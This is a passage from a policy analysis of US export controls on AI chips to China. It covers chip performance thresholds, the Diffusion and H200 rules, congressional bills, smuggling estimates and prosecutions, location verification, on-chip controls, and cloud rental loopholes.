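All of these estimates assume that dangerous abilities require a lot of compute. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that American policy relies far too much on this assumption, and that militaries can get what they need from small systems built for one task.

They give the example of Ukraine's armed forces, which use models with only millions of weights, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. These run on small Nvidia computers with roughly a fourteenth of the power of an H200, one of the company's data center chips. They also describe *Zhousidun*, an image collection of Chinese origin for training a model to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

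Similarly, in biology, Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. One H100 could do that in three days at the rate used above. They think such design tools could be crucial in developing biological weapons.

The delay formula gives zero or less for systems like these, because an actor that already has all the compute it needs has a *k* of 1 or below, and the logarithm of *k* is then zero or negative. A chip rule aimed at large clusters will not delay such an actor.

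Pilz and colleagues still expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, and the recent evidence on hacking supports this. Mythos got its hacking skills from broad training in software engineering, and the safeguards and emergency orders of 2026 concerned the largest models. A small model that recognizes ships can guide a weapon, but it can't read an unfamiliar program and work out how to break into it. Gupta and Reddie's examples show that chip controls miss an important class of military AI, but the controls may still delay the abilities that need large models.

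Gupta and Reddie also mention DeepSeek-R1, a powerful model trained on chips that American rules allowed at the time. This example is harder to dismiss because R1 is the kind of general model the controls were meant to hold back. It still fits the delay formula, since better methods made up for fewer chips, and it is evidence that the delay can be short.

Their political argument is stronger. They argue that because the US government never defined which harmful uses it wanted to prevent, it could move its chip thresholds whenever commercial interests changed. They cite the December 2025 decision to let approved Chinese customers buy H200 chips in return for a share of the revenue. They propose defining AI weaponization by a system's harmful uses and abilities, and basing the rules on regularly updated tests of what AI systems can do.

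Such tests would measure danger better than a count of operations does, but they can't fully replace limits on compute. Governments can test a model only after it has been trained, and a hostile state has no reason to hand its models over. Chip controls act earlier and don't need the developer's cooperation. For small specialized systems, governments have to restrict something other than chips. For biology, Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would apply whatever model the buyer had used.

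## Setting limits on chip sales

A government that restricts chip sales needs a number that separates chips requiring a license from chips anyone may buy. It also has to decide which buyers the limit covers and whether some of them can still buy restricted chips under certain conditions. The United States has changed its rules repeatedly since 2022, often because a chip designer or buyer had found a way around them.

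### Measuring a chip

BIS measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance, or TPP:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bit length}$$

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. AI programs often use short, imprecise numbers because a chip can process more of them per second. The H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying each speed, in trillions, by its bit length gives about 15,800 in both cases, so the score does not depend on which format the manufacturer advertises. When the formats give different results, the highest one counts.

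The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and therefore the same TPP. Nvidia's B300, from the later Blackwell generation, can do up to 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 60,000. Its TPP would be only about 40,000 if measured on 8-bit numbers, so the official figure overstates its advantage for work that needs more precision.

TPP describes a theoretical peak. The realistic H100 speed used earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, is about 40% of the 16-bit peak.

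A limit on TPP alone would be easy to avoid, because a designer could split a fast chip's design into several slower chips. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of just under 4,000, and a buyer could wire four of them together. BIS therefore also uses **performance density**, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The H100 measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is 19.4, and a quarter of it would have the same density.

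Neither measure covers memory, which often determines how fast a finished model can answer. To produce each token for a single user, a chip has to read nearly all the model's weights from memory. The hypothetical model from earlier has 100 billion weights, stored in a 100-gigabyte file. Two H100s can together read 6.7 terabytes a second, so they can produce at most 67 tokens a second. Two of Nvidia's H20s, a chip with 15% of the H100's TPP, can read 8 terabytes a second and produce up to 80 tokens a second.

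The H100s perform better when they serve many users at once, because one pass through the weights can then produce a token for each user, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. They are also far better for training. But a limit on TPP alone can let through a chip that is very good at running models.

These are the manufacturers' figures for the chips that matter most in the American rules. AMD makes the MI325X, and Nvidia makes the others.

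| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Speed of links to other chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 600 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | 900 |
| MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | 900 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 8,000 | 1,800 |

### Chips designed to pass under the limit

The October 2022 rule required a license for chips whose speed multiplied by bit length reached 4,800 and whose links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. The A100, then Nvidia's main data center chip, barely met both conditions. The condition on links made some sense, because chips in a training cluster constantly exchange results, and slow links leave them waiting.

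Nvidia responded by slowing the links between chips. The A800 and H800 had the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100, but their links ran at 400 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia could sell them to China without a license. Engineers can partly make up for slow links by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model from which it developed R1.

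BIS dropped the condition on links in October 2023. Since then a data center chip has needed a license if it meets any of these tests:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a performance density of 1.6 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 3.2 or more

This covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under the limits in the second and third tests. It kept the chip's memory fast because the rule did not limit memory speed.

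In April 2025, BIS used an is-informed letter to require a license for the H20 and chips with similar memory or link speeds. The Trump administration reversed course that summer and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue.

Nvidia designed compliant chips much faster than BIS changed the rules. It announced the A800 about a month after the October 2022 rule, and BIS took a year to restrict it. The H20 followed within weeks of the October 2023 rule, and BIS did not restrict it until April 2025, so the rules permitted these chips for most of the period. A rule could prevent this by covering any new chip above a low threshold, whatever its design. Congress has since considered a bill that would do so.

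### Which countries and which companies

Chips sold legally in one country can end up in another, and a Chinese company can buy them through a foreign subsidiary. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 dealt with this by requiring licenses worldwide and sorting countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could import chips almost freely. For arms-embargoed countries such as China, BIS would normally refuse a license.

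Most of the world was in the middle tier, including India, Poland, Switzerland and Singapore. Each country in this tier could import a total of 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Small orders didn't count toward the cap, and companies that met security requirements could apply to exceed it.

Industry and partner governments protested, and in May 2025, before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The promised replacement was vague, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster. BIS did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026.

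This left an unintended gap. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to sell advanced chips to companies with Chinese parents, even if those companies were outside China. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had folded this requirement into a worldwide one. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some sellers could conclude that the older one had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on May 31, explains that the older requirement had applied all along.

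The wording was confusing, but not everyone misread it. Covington (2026), another law firm, had told clients in January that the administration was still enforcing the requirement, and Nvidia said it had received a letter to that effect. Even so, a source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through the gap in about a year (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). This is one anonymous person's estimate, but if it is roughly right, a drafting problem let through several times as many chips as the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country in three years. The guidance also let data centers keep using the chips they already had.

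A Chinese company can also design its own chip and order it from TSMC through a shell company. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, said the May guidance left this route open because chip factories no longer had to check such orders as carefully. The November 2026 rule narrows the ways a factory can show that an order from an unapproved designer is not for a restricted AI chip.

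The same rule, in effect since November 19, requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. It also restores older license requirements for several groups of countries and covers data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Under the five-country requirement, sellers don't need a license to supply qualifying buyers with an American headquarters or parent, but they have to report those sales. A qualifying American cloud company can therefore equip its own data center in Malaysia without the license a Malaysian competitor would need.

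This is a much lighter burden than the Diffusion Rule's worldwide system. It is also easier to evade, because smugglers can move to a sixth country, and BIS cannot add that country to the list until it notices the shift.

### Selling the H200 under conditions

In January 2026 BIS began allowing exports of powerful AI chips to China, which it had nearly always refused under its earlier rules. It now decides case by case whether to license chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Federal Register, 2026). Those limits are just above the figures for AMD's MI325X and exclude the Blackwell chips. An H200 has more than three times the TPP at which a chip normally needs a license, and more than six times the TPP of an H20.

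The exporter has to meet several conditions.

**Volume.** The total TPP of a chip model shipped to China can't exceed half of the total shipped to American customers since sales of that model began. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could send 500,000 to China, ten times the Diffusion Rule's cap for a middle-tier country. The limit rises with American sales, so shipments of a model to China must stay below those to American customers but have no fixed cap. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.

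**Testing.** Before the chips are exported, an independent laboratory in the United States has to confirm their specifications using a sample it chooses from each batch. This makes it hard to pass off a faster chip as an H200. Since TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, they have to enter the United States for testing, and Covington expects them to incur a 25% import tariff when they do. President Trump announced in December 2025 that the government would receive 25% of these sales.

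The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons work and describe how the buyer will check its own customers. It must also list any remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries, or who have parent companies there.

The conditions on users are much weaker than the laboratory test, which measures the chip itself. A laboratory can't determine how someone in Shanghai will use the chip two years later, so the exporter relies largely on what the buyer says.

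The exception covers only exports from the United States to customers in China and Macau. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to Chinese companies that want the same chips for data centers in other countries. This seems backwards if the aim is to monitor the chips, though it stops Chinese companies from building computing power in places where American firms want to sell.

Soon after BIS announced the rule, the Chinese government reportedly told several companies that it would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as university research. Covington points out that Chinese regulators could therefore block many of the sales BIS had just agreed to allow.

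### Chipmaking equipment and memory

If China can make enough good AI chips itself, limits on imports lose most of their effect. Controls on chipmaking equipment and memory are meant to prevent this. In the delay formula, they slow the growth of China's computing power (*h*), which lengthens the delay more than a one-time cut in supply does.

The October 2022 rules restricted American equipment for Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and barred Americans from helping those factories without a license. China has never been able to buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Its chipmakers use older deep ultraviolet immersion machines, whose light has a wavelength about fourteen times as long. A factory can print very fine patterns with these machines by exposing the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns. SMIC has made chips for Huawei this way, but the extra steps take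 time and cause more defects.

AI chips need fast memory as well as fast processors. In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, including memory from South Korea that depends on American technology. The Chinese company CXMT is developing its own high-bandwidth memory but needs advanced equipment to make it, so the equipment and memory controls reinforce each other.

The Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, introduced export controls in 2023, but these are narrower than the American ones. China has imported hundreds of immersion lithography machines from the Netherlands, according to the *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), a paper from the Vandenberg Coalition, an American foreign policy group that supports tighter rules. Unlike Nvidia's chips, these machines need constant servicing by their manufacturer, the Dutch company ASML, so governments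 keep some control over them even after they are exported. If ASML's engineers stopped coming, the machines would gradually become less useful.

### What Congress wants to change

Two bills would put many of these decisions into law. Representative Brian Mast, a Republican, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, as the administration moved to allow H200 sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). A bipartisan group of senators followed with its own version in April.

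The June 2026 text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), divides advanced chips into two classes. Chips that BIS already controls, and those with very fast memory or links, would need a license for sale to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The memory test would cover the H20, which fell below the 2023 limits. Before approving a sale, BIS would have to certify that the buyer does not support the country's military, intelligence or surveillance work, and give two congressional committees at least 30 days to review the sale.

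BIS would have to refuse every license for chips with a TPP of at least 21,000 or a performance density of at least 21. The H200, with a TPP of 15,800 and a performance density of 19.4, would narrowly remain eligible for a license, but the B300 would not. For chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, the ban would begin at the ordinary license thresholds, including the TPP of 4,800, so Nvidia could no longer design a somewhat slower chip for China each time the rules changed.

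The bill would also cancel existing licenses and halt new approvals until the Commerce Department delivered a national AI strategy. Its certification rules would probably restrict sales more than its provision for a congressional veto, because Congress could block a sale only by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The same process has applied to arms sales since 1976, and in 2019 President Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

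As introduced by its sponsor, Representative Michael Baumgartner, the MATCH Act would ban sales of the most important chipmaking machines to anyone in China and restrict all factories run by five Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC, Huawei and CXMT. The ban covered immersion lithography tools. It also covered cryogenic etching tools, which carve very deep, narrow holes at low temperatures. Lawmakers later removed the blanket ban on the etching tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

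Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching rules on sales and servicing. After that, the United States would apply the foreign direct product rule to companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, whose machines contain American technology. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that a company that defied the rule could be fined, have its assets seized or lose access to American technology. The threat is credible because these companies can't easily replace American parts.

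Both bills are now part of the annual defense bill for fiscal 2027, together with the Chip Security Act, which deals with smuggling. The House passed its version of the defense bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier because of the war in Iran, not chips (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

On December 8, negotiators released a joint text that includes all three chip measures. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, wrote that the House could vote that week. The bill must then pass the Senate and be signed by the president. McGuire told them the new text would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and includes a softer MATCH Act that still covers several important machines China can buy now. The June version of the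 chip ban had no end date, while the new one would expire in mid-2028, when Blackwell will be four years old.

### Whether to sell or deny

Selling chips to China brings in money that Nvidia and AMD can spend on developing better ones, and the U.S. government gets a share. But when chips are scarce, other customers would buy many of them anyway, so sales to China add less to total revenue than the chips sell for. Tiahrt (2026) argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should leave the chip measures out of the defense bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry.

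Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Developers who use Nvidia's chips write their programs with Nvidia's software, which makes it hard to switch to Huawei. If they can't buy from Nvidia, they have to switch, and their orders pay for Huawei's next generation of chips. On this view, a ban delays Chinese AI but helps create a competitor that the United States can't control.

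China's reluctance to import H200s suggests that this argument is partly right, since Beijing would have little reason to keep American chips out if they posed no threat to Chinese chipmakers. But it also shows that the United States can't make China dependent just by offering to sell. Beijing can let in the chips that its best laboratories need and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei, so it gets most of the benefit of American chips without relying on them much.

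Supporters of a ban think the chips would directly strengthen China's military and intelligence services. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, endorsed the AI Overwatch Act for this reason. Chips for running models can serve a civilian company and a hacking unit on the same day, and a certificate from the exporter does little to keep the hacking unit from using them.

Sales would also shorten the delay. By the formula used earlier, doubling a Chinese developer's computing power would let it train a given model roughly three to five months sooner, depending on how fast compute requirements fall. The developer could also run twice as many copies of the model.

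In a survey for the Reagan National Defense Forum, 57% of Americans supported strict limits on sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). This support may help the bills pass, but it doesn't show whether selling the chips would hold back Chinese chipmakers.

Stopping chip sales while China can still buy the equipment to make its own is probably the worst combination, because it gives Huawei a protected market and the means to supply it. The case for a ban is much stronger if the equipment controls work. It is still uncertain how far sales would slow China's own chip development. The June text of the AI Overwatch Act would require the Commerce Department to determine, as part of a national strategy, whether China would reduce its work on domestic chips if it could buy American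 ones.

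## Finding diverted chips

A chip sold legally in Malaysia can be in Shenzhen a week later. Moving chips to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them is called diversion, and it weakens every limit on sales described so far. Enforcers have to work out how much diversion occurs, who is behind it and where the chips have gone.

### How many chips get through

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a median estimate of 140,000 AI chips smuggled to China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

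The estimate comes from a model of two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots of chips from resellers in other countries and ship them to China. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy large lots directly from server makers and send some of the chips to China. The researchers gave each unknown, such as the number of front companies or the size of an order, a range based on known cases. They ran the calculation many times with random values from those ranges.

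Chinese law doesn't forbid selling these chips inside China, so dealers advertise openly. The researchers found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces, and the stock that sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s. The researchers consider this data patchy and probably unreliable, but the figure is in the same range as their estimate.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers the period through the end of 2025 and estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It approaches the total from two sides. The first starts with the cases that prosecutors and journalists have described, and in simplified form the calculation is

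$$\text{smuggled} = \frac{\text{alleged} \times \text{share that reached China}}{\text{share of smuggling detected}}$$

The known allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If half of those reached China and a quarter of all smuggling is detected, the total smuggled into China is 564,000. With a detection rate of 80%, the total would be 176,000, and with 10% it would be 1.4 million. Epoch AI's full model gives a similar result for this part of the estimate, with a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate is mostly a guess, based partly on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud.

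The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by what each sells in a year, and gives a median of 700,000. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely on some of the same news reports.

If the central estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power, adding roughly 50% to what legal imports and its own factories supplied. By the delay formula, a Chinese developer that got its share of the extra chips could train a given model about two to three months sooner.

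Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power allegedly diverted. Large operations are more likely to attract investigators and reporters, so small dealers may account for more than this share suggests. Still, stopping one large front company probably prevents more diversion than closing dozens of market stalls.

### What gave the smugglers away

The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) counts seventeen defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the second Trump administration. Court records from these cases show what enforcers can look for.

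Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the Justice Department, they and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips over about seven months. The Wire China traced the payments through the court documents. On January 15, 2025, a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid the same amount to the server maker Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 2,400 chips. A buyer who uses another party's money may be buying on someone else's behalf, and a bank or supplier can check for that before anything ships.

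The shipping papers were less helpful. The local Texas news site Covering Katy reports that Hsu described one shipment as "Computer Servers" and sent it to Singapore, and it then went to Hong Kong. Commerce agents stopped a later shipment in Atlanta, but it held only 32 chips. Others charged in the same operation allegedly put labels from a made-up brand on Nvidia chips and declared them as generic computer parts, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025).

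The Supermicro case is much bigger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged two men who had worked for the American server maker Super Micro Computer, and an outside broker, with diverting Nvidia servers through a front company in Southeast Asia. The front company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors say $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025, according to Converge Digest, a technology news site. The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. Of the two former employees, Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Ruei-Tsang Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which says the men violated its policies.

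Prosecutors say the front company had far too little capacity to store or use so many servers. A supplier could have noticed this by comparing the orders with the buyer's floor space and power supply, without investigating who owned the company.

Inspections missed the scheme because the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* describes surveillance footage of Sun and another broker preparing for a visit by Commerce Department officials. They used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers on real server boxes, then moved the stickers to the dummies. The dummies did not work, so an inspector who asked to see a few of them running would have discovered this.

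Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat smuggler reveals earlier shipments, which makes smuggling easier to detect than to intercept. Detecting shipments after they arrive helps prosecutors but does less to delay China. Servers that reached China in spring 2025 could have been running for ten months by the time of the March 2026 charges, and American courts could not recover them.

### The Megaspeed case

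US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company with data centers in Malaysia, of helping to move Nvidia's best chips to China. *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer* (Tatlow, 2026) cites company records showing that Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million to almost $3 billion in 2024.

Before the criminal charges, the strongest public evidence of diversion was a gap of about 50,000 between the number of Nvidia chips Megaspeed had imported and the number Nvidia found at its sites. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 by November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI used for its estimate. Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. The rest could have been in storage, in transit or at places Nvidia did not visit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

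The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors connected Megaspeed to the Supermicro case. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges that Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, conspired with Liaw and Chang. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), Shao allegedly paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers, including a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military, and arranged the servers' shipment to China.

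Supermicro stopped selling to Megaspeed in about February 2025 because of compliance concerns. Prosecutors say Liaw got around this by having Sun order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company. If so, refusing to sell to Megaspeed by name did not keep it from buying Supermicro's servers.

The indictment charges three men, not Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, says it takes export law "extremely seriously" and has offered to cooperate with investigators. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that his company had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips, but promised to look further.

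The case became a political crisis in November 2026, partly because US authorities suspected a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang of spying for Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about the company, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The joint statement was partly a reply to such criticism. Commerce had opened an investigation, as it said, but the general rules for the region stayed loose for more than a year after Commerce agents visited Megaspeed.

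The government tightened export controls within days with the November rule, which brought Singapore and Malaysia under its license requirement. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, called for new export controls in the annual defense bill.

A license requirement lets BIS question a company like Megaspeed before its chips arrive. It might not have caught the alleged Japanese order, however, because Japan is not one of the five countries that BIS singled out for diversion risk.

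### Too many chips to count

BIS can't follow every chip. CNAS put BIS's enforcement budget at about $55 million a year, which covers all the goods it controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 280,000 chips to China in 2025, so BIS had less than $200 to spend on each one. An H100 costs about $25,000 from a server maker, and buyers in China may pay one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so the smuggler's markup could be at least $12,500 a chip.

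Far more chips have also been sold than officials could count by hand. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The White House asked for a 64% increase in BIS's total budget for 2026, to $313 million, but even that would not pay for a full inventory.

Inspectors can detect large-scale diversion by checking a small random sample of chips. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were missing, an inspector who picked ten serial numbers at random and asked to see those chips would have a 99% chance of finding at least one gone. The sample can stay small even if the company has a million chips, as long as a similar share is missing.

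The inspector has to choose the sample, give little notice and see the machines running. Otherwise, the company can prepare dummies. BIS also needs to know which serial numbers should be at the site. CNAS proposes that companies notify BIS whenever they export a controlled chip, re-export it or transfer its ownership, which would let officials find some discrepancies without visiting the site. CNAS also suggests paying whistleblowers. They could have been useful in the Supermicro case, since moving thousands of servers and building fake ones takes a lot of people.

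### Asking a chip where it is

Location verification would let officials check many chips without visiting them. It relies on the fact that a signal can't travel faster than light.

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware, which no other chip has, and sends back the result.
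3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the matching public key, which the manufacturer has on file.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

The random number keeps someone from recording an old reply and playing it back. If *v* is the speed of the signal and *t* is the round-trip time, the chip can be no farther away than

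$$d_{\max} = \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second. If a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the sender. It is probably much closer, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign the reply.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in a nearby Malaysian data center. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply over fiber. A reply in 3 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen. The chip's owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal arrive sooner.

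A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is in China, because a busy network can also delay replies from chips elsewhere. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest time. The server also has to be close to the chip, especially near the Chinese border. A server in Hanoi, about 140 kilometers from the border, would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China by this calculation alone.

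There are several ways to defeat the method.

If someone extracts a chip's key, any cheap computer in Malaysia can answer the challenge on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen, so the method depends on making the key difficult to extract. Forwarding the challenge to the real chip doesn't work, because the round trip to Shenzhen still delays the reply.

Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 kilometers a second, about 50% faster than light in ordinary fiber. If a signal's round trip to a chip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can therefore be at most 1,500 kilometers away.

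**Corrupting the server.** Someone who controls the trusted server can move it or falsify its timer.

The owner can keep a chip from responding by disconnecting it from the internet or blocking the test. Officials then know which chips to look for but not where they are, and the chips can keep working.

Even an accurate location check shows only where a chip is, so it would not stop a Chinese company from using a chip in Malaysia over a network. But it would make smuggling harder, because a diverted chip could no longer pass as one still in Malaysia. Investigators would also learn which chips had disappeared, and so which exporters and buyers to question.

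### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 and now part of the defense bill, would require some way of detecting diversion for every covered chip exported. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

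The bill would let Commerce choose the method. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include inspections, statements by companies about where their chips are, and location signals from the chips themselves. Company statements are the weakest option, because a company that builds dummy servers will also sign a false statement. If Commerce accepted them, the law could change very little.

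Rehman, who stresses having no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, and predictable audits would give a dishonest company time to prepare. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case suggest this gap is serious. Commerce could close it with regulations that require visits at short notice.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

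Nvidia's own product supports Foster's version. In December 2025 the company confirmed that it had built software that can show which country its chips are running in. Customers choose whether to install it, so an honest operator can use it to prove where its chips are, but a smuggler would leave it off.

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors and argued that a built-in off switch would be a weakness hackers could exploit.

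This argument is much stronger against an off switch than against a location check. For a location check, a chip can sign a random number without letting anyone read its data or shut it down. But a Chinese buyer may not trust an American company's assurance that the software does nothing else, and tracking gives Beijing another reason to favor Huawei. Chips that the United States doesn't intend to sell to China don't raise this problem, though buyers in other countries may have similar worries.

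### Controls built into the chip

A location check can reveal a smuggled chip but doesn't stop it from running. Some researchers want chips that count their own operations and stop when they reach a licensed limit. A smuggled chip would then be useless unless someone renewed its license.

Ansari compares three designs. The cheapest would adapt the H100's existing counters, which track operations and memory use. Nvidia built these counters to find faults, and software can access them, so they would offer little protection against a determined owner.

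A second design spreads about 10,000 locks across the chip, each able to block part of its work. At up to 40,000 transistors each, they would use up to 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or half a percent. An attacker would have to disable many of them, but they would be exposed all over the chip. The third design puts a separate guard processor in a tamper-proof case between the chip and everything it communicates with. The guard processor is easier to protect, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has shown how much it would slow the chip down.

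None of these is ready. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the controls. If work began now, the controls would be useful between 2032 and 2034, while the delays calculated earlier range from a few months to two years. The system would not cover chips already sold.

Ansari argues that these controls can be breakable as long as they reliably show tampering, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use. This approach makes sense for a data center that inspectors can revisit, but it does little about a chip already in a Chinese warehouse, where nobody will check the seal.

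## Limiting rented computing power

Instead of smuggling chips, a Chinese developer can rent them in a Malaysian data center, send its training data over the internet and download the finished model. Until November 2026, American export law allowed most such arrangements.

### Why renting was legal

In January 2009, long before anyone trained large language models, BIS issued an advisory opinion concluding that a company providing computing power over a network is not an exporter, even if a customer uses that power to create controlled technology and then downloads it. In 2014 it applied similar reasoning to online software and decided that a customer who uses a program without downloading it has not received an export.

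*What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) credits the 2014 BIS opinion with letting the online software industry grow quickly, because providers did not have to treat every customer as a possible export. The law firm adds that BIS wrote these opinions about particular facts and never meant them to cover all of cloud computing.

The chip controls of 2022 made this position much more important. A Chinese company that could no longer buy an H100 could still rent one in the United States or many other countries. BIS required a license for some military and intelligence uses (Hwang, iNews24, 2026), but its rules did not cover most commercial training.

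The largest Chinese companies used this freedom. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to a second article by Hwang. Some data center operators came to depend on such customers. DayOne, a Singapore company, got 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters believes is ByteDance.

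Chinese companies tried to reserve more computing capacity abroad when they expected Washington to act. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarizes a Reuters story based on three unnamed people. According to the story, a major Chinese cloud provider discussed locking in capacity, and other companies contacted data center operators.

### Two earlier remedies

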